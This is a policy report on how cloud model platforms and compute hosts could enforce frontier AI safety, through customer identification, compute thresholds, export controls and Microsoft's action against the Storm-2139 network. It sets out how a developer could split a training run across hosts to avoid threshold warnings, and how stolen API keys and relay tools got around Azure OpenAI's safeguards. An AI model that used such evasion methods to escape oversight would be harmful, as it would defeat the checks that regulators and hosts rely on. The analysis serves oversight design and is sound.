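# Cloud model platforms as enforcement points for frontier AI safety

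## How frontier models reach customers through clouds, and who can stop them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and the company that trains it, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is its developer. A business can buy access to a frontier model from the developer or through a cloud company from which it already rents computers and storage. The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, each run a model platform, a service on which customers use models from many developers with one account and one bill. Amazon's is Bedrock, part of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft's is Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry, on its Azure cloud. Google's is Vertex AI, which Google's current documentation calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. A cloud company that sells access to a model on its platform is the model's host, whether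 or not it trained the model.

Hosts matter to AI safety because they may be enforcement points, places in the supply chain where someone can check compliance with a rule and stop whoever breaks it. A host could turn away a customer or delist a model, which means removing it from the platform. A government could order the host to do either. How useful this power is depends on who holds the model, who can read the traffic and who bills the customer.

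### One request, from application to model and back

Before an insurer's claims software can use Bedrock to call Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models, someone at the insurer has to open an AWS account, pick the model from a catalogue and fill in a form describing the intended use. Anthropic tells users of its coding tool that AWS grants access immediately after the form is submitted. The form therefore records what the customer claimed to want, but it can hardly screen anyone out. *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, an Anthropic setup guide, lists Fable 5.1 as open to all Bedrock customers and Claude Mythos 5.1 as requiring verification. US proposals to make clouds identify their customers would add a legal duty at this sign-up stage.

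The insurer's software then signs each request with AWS credentials. AWS checks that the signature is genuine, that the account has permission to use this model, and that the account has not exceeded its quota. The default quota is 2 million input tokens (word fragments) a minute. A customer can ask AWS for up to 5 million, but Anthropic has to approve anything higher.

The prompt, which is the text the software sends, then reaches the machines that run the model. These machines hold the model's weights, the billions of trained numbers that make it up. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps each developer's models in a separate deployment account inside its own network, and developers cannot access these accounts. Anthropic, which trained Claude, confirms that its personnel cannot access the infrastructure on which AWS runs the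 model, so AWS controls the copy that its customers use.

AWS is also the company that can read the conversation. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may automatically scan traffic for breaches of its own terms or the developer's. For Fable 5.1, AWS employees may read what the scan flags. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, any text AWS retains does not go to Anthropic. The insurer receives the answer, and the charge appears on its AWS bill.

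If the scan finds something suspicious, AWS emails the address on the account and asks for an explanation. It may suspend the customer's access to one model, or to all of Bedrock, for breaking the terms or for not replying. Anthropic cannot suspend access itself, and it cannot see the insurer's prompts or reach the machines. If it learned of misuse from another source, it would have to ask AWS to act.

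### Run by the host, or only sold by it

The same insurer could use the same AWS account to buy the same model under a quite different arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service that customers sign up for in the AWS console and pay for through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for other companies' software. Anthropic runs the model, sets the quotas and handles the text, while AWS receives identity and billing data. The customer tells Anthropic its name, country and intended use, and accepts Anthropic's usage policy directly. Each request still passes through an AWS gateway that checks the login and forwards a token to Anthropic, so AWS could cut off access, but it would do so without having seen the text.

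Microsoft's platform also mixes the two arrangements. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, which it classes as Azure Direct Models, in its own environment, and OpenAI has no access to prompts. For Claude, Microsoft states that Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor, the party that handles customers' text on their behalf. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who handles the text | Who bills | Who can cut access |
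|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS Marketplace | AWS at the login, Anthropic behind it |
| OpenAI models in Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Azure Marketplace | Microsoft at the login, Anthropic behind it |
| Other developers' models on Foundry's pay-per-use service | Microsoft | Microsoft | Azure Marketplace | Microsoft |

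The labels on these services can mislead customers about who runs them. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* offers some models in a version "Hosted on Azure", which Anthropic operates on Microsoft's machines. Anthropic's safety systems flag content for Anthropic to review. The strongest models, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure. These models raise the most serious safety concerns, and Microsoft's role is limited to reselling access to them and controlling the login.

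The last row of the table shows the older, more general arrangement. The developer sets the price, the licence and the countries of sale, and Microsoft hosts the model and processes the text. Microsoft commits in *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* not to share prompts with the developer, though it may share customers' contact details and usage volumes. Microsoft applies a content filter to these language models by default, but customers can switch the filter off on the deployment page.

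On Vertex AI, Google designates certain models from other companies as "Advanced AI", including every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol. Google logs all prompts and responses for these models, and both Google and the developer run automated tools over the logs. Google's employees may contact the customer, and Google may suspend or end the customer's access to the platform or to all of Google Cloud. No developer can match that last sanction, because a company that loses its cloud account may lose its databases and website along with the model.

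The powers described above are defaults, and some customers negotiate exemptions from them. A customer with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separately signed contract, is exempt from human review when it uses Google's own models. Microsoft lets "managed customers" apply for modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, no employee reads their flagged text, although automated review may continue. Such contracts are typical of large organisations, so hosts are likely to have the least visibility into some of their heaviest users.

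### How concentrated the route is

The case for treating hosts as an enforcement point starts from the premise that there are few of them, which is true of the cloud market as a whole. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 63% of enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier. The trade publication CRN, using Synergy's data, reported in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) that the share had reached 67% by the second quarter of 2026.

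*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's share of the cloud market fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Google's rose by three. Synergy estimated their shares at 29% and 13% a year earlier, which would now put Amazon near 26% and Google near 16%. The Amazon estimate roughly fits its quarterly revenue of $46 billion, reported in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026), in a market of $168 billion.

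But those billions pay for storage, databases and rented processors as well as calls to models. Testing the premise properly would require knowing how much frontier model use runs through hosts and how much customers buy directly from developers. Neither Synergy's market shares nor the hosts' own statistics give that split. In the third quarter of 2026, Synergy ranked Anthropic among the ten largest sellers of cloud infrastructure services for the first time, which suggests that direct sales may be large. However, the ranking does not separate what Anthropic sold directly from what it sold with a host's help.

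Model counts are less useful than they look. In *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026), AWS channel chief Ruba Borno says Bedrock has "over a hundred models." Microsoft says Foundry's users include developers at more than 80,000 enterprises and "digital natives." It advertises more than 11,000 models on the platform, but its technical documentation gives the number as more than 1,900. Most of Foundry's models come from partners and community contributors. They include hundreds of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, so delisting one does little more than make it less convenient to use.

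Enforcement depends on how many sellers offer the same frontier model. All three hosts sell both Claude and OpenAI's models. Counting the developer's own service, most of the models in question are available from at least four sellers. Anthropic tells customers that they can run workloads on more than one platform and "fail over" between them during an outage. A customer suspended by one host can switch in the same way, unless the others learn of the suspension and act on it too. For a closed model, the narrowest point in the supply chain is usually the developer, which is a single company, rather than any of its hosts.

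Some customers have fewer ways to get Claude. Anthropic directs organisations that need certain US government security clearances for their systems, or readiness for US health-privacy rules, to Bedrock, so an agency or hospital with those needs cannot simply move to Anthropic's own service if AWS refuses it. Switching is also difficult for ordinary companies. Microsoft markets Claude in Foundry by arguing that AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data more often than over model quality. This is a marketing claim, but if it is even partly right, a customer refused by its host would face months of paperwork, which gives the host real but temporary leverage.

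### From renting out computers to selling models

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for using clouds as enforcement points, but it concerns compute providers rather than model platforms. Compute providers rent out the processors on which developers train and run AI. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, and few firms can supply them. Regulators rely heavily on what developers report about themselves, and compute providers could act as intermediaries by checking those reports. Governments already use other private firms as intermediaries. Banks must verify identities and stop illicit money flows, and airlines must keep passenger records and refuse boarding in specified cases.

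Heim and colleagues give the compute provider four roles. As a *securer*, it protects models and data from theft and attack. As a *record keeper*, it collects high-level information about who uses its machines and how much. As a *verifier*, it checks customers' identities, particular activities and some broad properties of their systems, such as whether a deployed model has the licence it needs. As an *enforcer*, it limits or withdraws computing power from customers who break the rules. It might refuse to deploy an unlicensed model, or shut down a system that has begun to spread like a computer worm.

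According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud provider can probably use billing records and basic hardware readings to tell training from inference and estimate how much computing a job has used, without reading confidential data. To check which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a given safety test, the provider currently needs access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues think that further research on "confidential computing" may let customers prove such details without revealing other sensitive data. Their scheme targets only very large jobs, costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so only a few customers would have to comply. They also warn that several countries would need to adopt the scheme, or developers would move their work to wherever oversight is lightest.

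This argument does not cover model platforms. In a footnote, Heim and colleagues exclude services that provide access to ready-made models, adding only that the four roles "could still help" if someone wanted to regulate those services. Extending the argument to model platforms is therefore a further step, and it changes much of the argument.

A scheme built for a handful of developers would have to cover the tens of thousands of organisations that use a platform like Foundry. It would also need different evidence. A host can detect a training run large enough to produce a dangerous model by its size, whereas a dangerous question to a finished model may cost a few cents and look like any other in the usage records. To catch it, the host has to examine the text. This could make the host of a model platform much better informed than a company that only rents out processors, but it brings back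 the intrusion on privacy that Heim and colleagues had designed their scheme to avoid.

The roles may also be split between companies. On Bedrock, AWS can fill all four: it guards the working copy of the weights, keeps the logs, reviews flagged traffic and can suspend the customer. With Claude in Foundry, Anthropic secures the model and inspects its use, Microsoft keeps the account and billing records, and either company could cut the customer off. If a law required "the host" to verify how customers use a model, AWS could comply for Bedrock, but Microsoft would have only login and billing records to work from in Foundry.

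### Why a model is harder to police than a post

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, explain why treating a model like any other upload fails, even though platforms have long experience of removing users' content. They studied sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can post a model for others to download or try out.

In 2022 the YouTuber and machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher took an open-source language model and trained it further on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He then deployed a chatbot built on the model there, and it posted more than 30,000 times. Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that fitted the case. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but was at first willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and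 disabled the features that let visitors run it with a click. Staff later blocked access completely. One anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool", which could be used for research on detecting toxic speech as well as for harassment.

Gorwa and Veale build their analysis on that ambiguity. A model contains content, in that it can reproduce material from its training data, and this exposes the company offering it to claims over copyright or illegal images. It is also a tool whose harm depends on how people use it. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but nobody can inspect a general-purpose model and see the fraud or malware that one user in a million will extract from it, which the developer may never have intended. Gorwa and Veale found that marketplaces responded by improvising with licences, restricted access and automated filters. The sites operated in "a sort of regulatory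 vacuum" between the laws on online platforms and the laws on AI.

Their marketplaces differ from Bedrock or Vertex AI, where the host chooses its suppliers and signs contracts with them. A hyperscaler also has more lawyers than Hugging Face had available staff in 2022. But the tool problem is just as serious for cloud hosts. To stop misuse of a frontier model, a host must either judge individual customers from their traffic or withdraw the model from everyone, including the great majority who use it for ordinary work such as processing insurance claims.

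### Leverage or diffused accountability

One view is that concentration among the hosts gives regulators and developers leverage. Three companies already know their customers at least well enough to bill them. Their contracts allow them to suspend customers, and they can do so within minutes. A rule that binds these companies reaches many businesses without the need to inspect each one.

The rival view is that the chain spreads responsibility so thinly that nobody answers for the result. The contracts give this some support. AWS tells customers that they are responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and what comes out. Microsoft refers questions about a developer's accountability for its model's outputs to the model's licence terms. On Vertex AI, Google monitors customers for compliance with rules that Anthropic wrote. After a disaster, the customer could point with some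 justification to the safeguards it had paid for, the developer to traffic it never saw, and the host to terms it did not write. Some hosts also own shares in developers, and may be slow to restrict a product they profit from as both seller and shareholder.

The two views can both be right about the same event, because the power to stop a customer is separate from the duty to give reasons for doing so. But they imply different policies. If the leverage is real, governments should use hosts as enforcement points and give them clear duties. If responsibility is mostly lost along the chain, new duties for hosts may only add another party to the dispute over who is responsible, and it would be better to hold the developer or the customer liable. Six questions help determine which description fits a given case.

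1. Who decided? A host may act on its own judgement, at a developer's request or on a government's order, and the public announcement does not always make clear which.
2. Under what rule? It could be a statute, an acceptable use policy (the contract terms that set out what customers may not do with a service), or nothing written down beforehand.
3. What could the host see? A company that reads prompts can act on evidence. One that sees only logins and bills depends on tips from outside.
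4. How fast did it act? A switch that takes minutes to throw is worth little if the decision takes a year.
5. What other route remained? The customer may have had another cloud, the developer's own service or downloadable weights, in which case the refusal moved the activity without ending it.
6. Who had to explain the decision, and to whom? Suspended customers, regulators, courts and shareholders can each demand different things, and sometimes none of them can demand anything.

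## The US plan to make clouds identify their customers

Unlike American banks, American cloud companies have no general duty to establish who a customer is before opening an account, so each company decides how much to ask at sign-up. Two presidents ordered the Commerce Department to change that, and in January 2024 the department proposed a rule. The proposal has stalled, but it is the closest the United States has come to a law requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

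### From hackers to AI training

The plan began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It directed the Commerce Department to make sellers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning rented processors, storage and networks, verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators caught up. Commerce asked for public comments that September, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. Commerce then published no draft rule for more than two years.

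President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, extended the plan to AI. It gave Commerce until 28 January 2024 to propose a rule requiring US providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity (Heim and Egan, 2023). The order's initial definition covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Lennart Heim, a co-author of *Governing Through the Cloud*, and Janet Egan, then a public policy student at Harvard, responded that December with a comment to Commerce, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They wanted Commerce to cover other kinds of dangerous models explicitly, so that a later redefinition could not drop them.

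The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two duties in one proposed rule, with comments due by 29 April 2024. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the AI-training reports. His own 2021 order remained in place, so Commerce could still have finished the identity checks, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a public tracker of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

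### What hosts would have had to do

The proposal would have required every US provider of IaaS to run a customer identification programme, a set procedure for finding out who was behind an account. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's summary, describes checks on foreign "beneficial owners", the people who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least 25% of it. A provider cannot tell that an American company has a foreign owner until it asks. Providers would therefore have had to identify the beneficial owners of all accounts, including American ones, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

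A customer could have avoided the checks by renting American machines from a reseller abroad. JD Supra's *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules* explains that the proposal would have let a host keep doing business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a programme of checks that met the same standard. If Commerce asked for a copy of that programme, the host would have had ten days to produce it. Hosts and resellers would also have needed a procedure for customers whose identity they could not verify, including steps to keep them out. Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* adds that they would have had to certify their compliance every year.

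As Akin notes, the proposal would also have allowed Commerce to prohibit a host from serving certain foreign customers or to attach conditions to their accounts. In those cases the host would only have carried out the government's decision, which is a clearer line of responsibility than most contracts between hosts and developers provide.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, would have set the penalties. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted upwards for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil maximum would have been $200 million for a host with a $100 million training contract, and the inflation-adjusted $250,000 for an account that spends $50 a month. A hyperscaler would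 hardly notice the smaller penalty unless Commerce found thousands of violations.

The rule probably did not cover model platforms. The definition that Akin quotes covers services on which the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined." Customers can do that on a rented server, but not when they send prompts to Claude on Bedrock, because AWS has already chosen and installed the software. In practice, the rule would still have reached many Bedrock customers, because they need an AWS account and the same account lets them rent servers. But a customer who bought Claude directly from Anthropic would not have faced this identity check, although the model and the possible misuse are the same.

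### How Egan and Heim's scheme would work

Shortly before Biden signed his order, Egan and Heim proposed a narrower design in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). It would closely examine only a few cloud customers, foreign or American, and leave the rest alone. They suggested that Commerce could combine it with the 2021 order, with light checks on all customers and full checks only on those with enough computing power to train a frontier model.

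The scheme sets a threshold for the total number of operations a customer's project uses. Egan and Heim chose this measure because cloud providers bill for chips by the hour and can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at the customer's data. They proposed starting at about the level used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of early and mid-2023. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so only a handful of developers would have reached the threshold. The government would review the number regularly, lowering it if better algorithms got more capability from less computing, or raising it if society became better at coping with the risks. In their comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan accepted 10^26 operations as a starting point because it excluded existing models but would cover the next generation.

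A customer approaching the threshold would have to prove its identity. Egan and Heim's list includes proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, the host would also collect dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. It would check these details against official registries and ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it.

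The host would then record every decision to provide or deny this much computing, and watch for changes. It would ask further questions if a customer said it would run a finished model but its usage looked like training, or if a customer ordered far more computing than its stated project needed.

The host would then compare each of these customers with a "high-risk" profile written by the government and report any match. Some of the suggested criteria are simple look-ups, such as whether the customer is on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. Others require judgement, such as whether a board has "significant ties" to a country of concern or whether the source of a customer's money is unclear.

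Refusing service is the last step, which Egan and Heim kept separate from reporting. A customer that matched the profile would not automatically lose service. The host would refuse customers that reached the threshold without completing the checks, or that another law barred, and the government could order the host to pause or stop service. To create such a legal bar, they recommended that Commerce prohibit hosts from providing above-threshold computing to organisations on the Entity List without a licence. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because a host can cut off access to rented chips at any time, while exported chips can't be recalled.

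The best feature of the design is that the host supplies facts the government lacks, while the government decides who is too dangerous to serve. A refused customer would know whose decision to challenge. The weak point is the high-risk profile, because a host that fears penalties has a strong incentive to report too much and to turn away customers whose only problem is awkward paperwork.

### Lessons from banking

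Egan and Heim took the idea from finance, where "know your customer" rules are decades old. Banks must identify their customers and the owners of corporate customers, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. US banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

The system is expensive, and private companies bear most of the cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The 2024 federal budget allotted FinCEN $229 million. A cloud version would be cheaper only if it had a high threshold and so covered far fewer customers. The 2024 proposal covered all foreign customers, which made it much more like banking in that respect.

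Regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split large sums across several accounts or days. This practice, called structuring, became a crime itself. Egan and Heim concluded from this that regulators should issue serious penalties early, and they suggested paying rewards to employees who report violations.

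Criminals also hid behind shell companies, which exist only on paper and conceal their owners. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement for companies to report their beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make this harder for cloud customers too. But FinCEN exempted companies formed in the US in March 2025. To find out who owned a Delaware company, a host would again have to rely mostly on what the company told it.

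Banking has international institutions that computing lacks. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. The Egmont Group links 166 national financial intelligence units. Egan and Heim proposed an equivalent for computing, but it would take years to build.

### Counting a training run

A host can estimate the size of a training run with one line of arithmetic:

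compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. To reach 10^26 operations, a developer needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. With 10,000 chips, that takes about 290 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million.

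Egan and Heim proposed that hosts set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the developer used a single host, the first warning would come after about 145 days and the second after about 230. In practice the host would know much sooner, because renting 10,000 scarce chips requires negotiating with its sales team.

Now suppose the developer splits the job equally among three hosts. It could use all three at once, or train at one host at a time and move the partly trained model to the next.

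| Arrangement | Chips at each host | Days at each host | Share of threshold each host sees | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 10,000 | 290 | 100% | At 50% and 80% |
| Three hosts at once | 3,333 | 290 | 33% | None |
| Three hosts in turn | 10,000 | 97 | 33% | None |

Splitting the job keeps every host below the first warning, though two hosts would not be enough, since each would reach exactly 50%. Developers prefer one large cluster because the chips must exchange data constantly over very fast connections during training, so using several hosts at once is slow and awkward. Using the hosts one after another avoids most of that problem, but each host then receives an order for 10,000 chips, which is conspicuous even if the running total stays low.

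The result also depends on how the host estimates utilisation. It knows the chip-hours from its bills, but it may not know how much of the chips' capacity the job used. If it cautiously assumes 100%, a third of this job counts as 83% of the threshold and triggers both warnings at all three hosts. But that assumption would also cause false alarms, because a customer whose real total was only 4 × 10^25 would appear to have reached 10^26. Any rule based on operations would have to specify how hosts estimate utilisation, or two hosts could report the same job differently.

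Egan and Heim's main answer to splitting is for hosts to share information. They suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. In the example, the three hosts would find the same developer on each list, add up the three shares of 33% and see the whole job. But Egan and Heim proposed sharing information only about customers approaching the threshold, and a customer at 33% might not qualify. Sharing would have to start much lower, perhaps at 10%, which would expose more customers. The method would also fail if the developer used three shell companies, unless the hosts had traced all three to the same owner.

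American competition law is another obstacle, because it restricts what rivals may tell each other about their customers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise concerns, and Egan and Heim wanted similar guidance for computing. They also suggested that hosts report total usage by region to Commerce every six months. The totals would not identify the developer, but they might reveal a surge of medium-sized jobs from one country and help officials decide where to look.

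### Why model requests are different

Egan and Heim's paper excludes inference, the running of a finished model, and their threshold would not work on a model platform because each request uses too little computation. A common approximation is that a model performs two operations per active parameter for each word fragment it processes. A model with 100 billion active parameters would therefore use about 2 × 10^14 operations on a request of 1,000 fragments, which is half a second's work for the chip in the example. A customer would have to send 500 billion such requests to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

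A threshold for computing use low enough to cover individual misusers would also cover nearly every other customer. A customer summarising legal files could use a thousand times more computing than one looking for a way into a hospital's network.

A host can justify spending weeks investigating a customer with a $139 million contract, and the customer will tolerate it. Neither would accept that for an account worth $50 a month. A platform with millions of small accounts would automate the checks by asking for an identity document and a payment card, both of which a determined criminal can borrow or steal.

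Identity checks would still have some use on model platforms. They would help a host keep out customers it had already banned, and would let governments apply rules that depend on nationality, which Anthropic could not check for its users in June 2026. But knowing who a customer is does not show what that customer is doing.

### Privacy and competitiveness

Cloud companies market their services as private, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Developers treat their training methods as trade secrets. A scheme that required hosts to inspect code or data would meet fierce resistance. Egan and Heim cited the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple as evidence of how strongly the technology industry and the public can react.

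They reply that the host needs only what it already has: chip-hours, the type of chip, and how the customer wants the chips connected. This is convincing about the size of a job but less so about its purpose, because training and large-scale inference can both occupy thousands of chips, and Egan and Heim conceded that a host would find it hard to verify what a customer told it. The reply also doesn't cover personal data. Directors and owners would have to hand over home addresses and identity numbers, and shared lists would give rival hosts some knowledge of one another's customers. Oversight may justify this for a few dozen corporate customers, but the 2024 proposal would have demanded identity data from a far larger group, including people who only wanted to host a website.

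The competitiveness objection is that developers will move to clouds with lighter oversight, and that the US will lose both revenue and the ability to see what they are doing. Heim and colleagues also warned of this move. Egan and Heim shared the worry, which is one reason they rejected a blanket ban. But they argued that few customers would be affected, that US companies owned most of the world's largest data centres, and that Washington could press other countries to adopt similar rules by threatening to withhold chips.

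That reply was written with hyperscalers in mind, but the 2024 proposal also covered much smaller companies, for which a compliance department is a serious expense. The i2Coalition, an association of cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and domain registrars, stressed in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members were small or medium-sized. A threshold like Egan and Heim's would have exempted nearly all of them.

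### What Washington did instead

By 2026 the government had shifted its attention from who rents computers in America to who rents American chips abroad. Export controls had long allowed such rentals. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 Commerce Department opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

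Commerce first added customer checks to some chip licences. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule that allowed case-by-case approval of certain chip exports to China, under conditions including customer-identity and remote-access safeguards.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires companies to have a licence to export advanced chips, or transfer them abroad, if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners. Those that already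 serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. If the chip in the example above reaches its peak speed in 16-bit calculations, it scores 16,000, so about 750 such chips would reach the threshold. They would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the new rule is much stricter than Egan and Heim's threshold. Because it measures capacity rather than accumulated use, a data centre can apply it before a job begins. The rule also counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder for a customer to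 split a job within one company's network, but it does not obviously stop the customer from spreading the work among unconnected companies.

This rule requires some clouds to vet their customers as a condition of getting chips. Its purpose is national security rather than general safety. It appears not to cover a data centre in Virginia whose chips never leave the country, whoever the customer is. The threshold also does not cover what a customer asks a finished model to do.

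Congress has not filled these gaps. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. In mid-November 2026, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no Senate vote. If the bill became law, hosts in the US would need to know which customers were foreign to obey any restrictions Commerce imposed, so it could bring identity checks back indirectly.

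In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report to Commerce any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Experience in banking gives little reason to expect much from voluntary reporting. Even when the law required banks to file reports, few did so until regulators began to impose penalties.

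## Microsoft acts against its own customers: stolen Azure OpenAI access and an Israeli military unit

In two cases fourteen months apart, Microsoft used its contractual power as a host to cut off access. The first involved thieves who ran OpenAI's models through Microsoft customers' accounts. The second involved a customer itself, Israel's defence ministry.

### Thieves with valid keys

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. An API key is a long string of characters that software sends with each request to identify the account, so anyone who copies the key can use the account. According to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), the thieves had taken keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft did not know how they had obtained every key, but it knew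 that programmers sometimes publish code with a working key still in it.

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and alleges that it produced thousands of harmful images. Many were sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes how some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access at various prices, and users made the images. The tools included a simple web page for typing requests and a relay server that passed them to Azure with a stolen key.

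Microsoft already vetted customers of Azure OpenAI, the service the group broke into. It set eligibility criteria, and anyone opening an Azure account had to give an accurate name, location and contact details. The thieves avoided these checks by using the accounts of companies that had passed them. The identity checks the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have had the same gap, since they identify only an account's owner, not the person using its key.

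Microsoft therefore had to find the misuse in the traffic. On Azure OpenAI, automated classifiers score prompts and outputs for harmful content, other software checks for suspicious patterns in a customer's requests, and authorised employees can read what these systems flag. The complaint does not specify which of these alerted Microsoft. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it normally emails the customer and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, offers a chance to explain or fix the problem. But Microsoft stores no prompts for customers it has allowed to turn off abuse monitoring, so investigators would have had much less evidence if the thieves had used only those customers' keys.

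### From revoked access to a lawsuit

Microsoft revoked the group's access "upon discovery" and added countermeasures, according to *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* by Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit. Masada did not say when this happened or how long the thieves had been using the keys. Microsoft could revoke access on its own, but the group could steal more keys, and it distributed its tools through websites that Microsoft did not control.

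To reach those, Microsoft needed a court. On 19 December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia under computer fraud, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws, as CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports. None of these laws was written for AI, and the case did not require a judge to decide what a model should be allowed to produce. Microsoft later accused three users of gaining unauthorized access even though, as far as it could tell, they had made nothing prohibited.

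A judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the company described as instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's docket page for *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group began to blame one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Others posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs online.

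On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the US and abroad.

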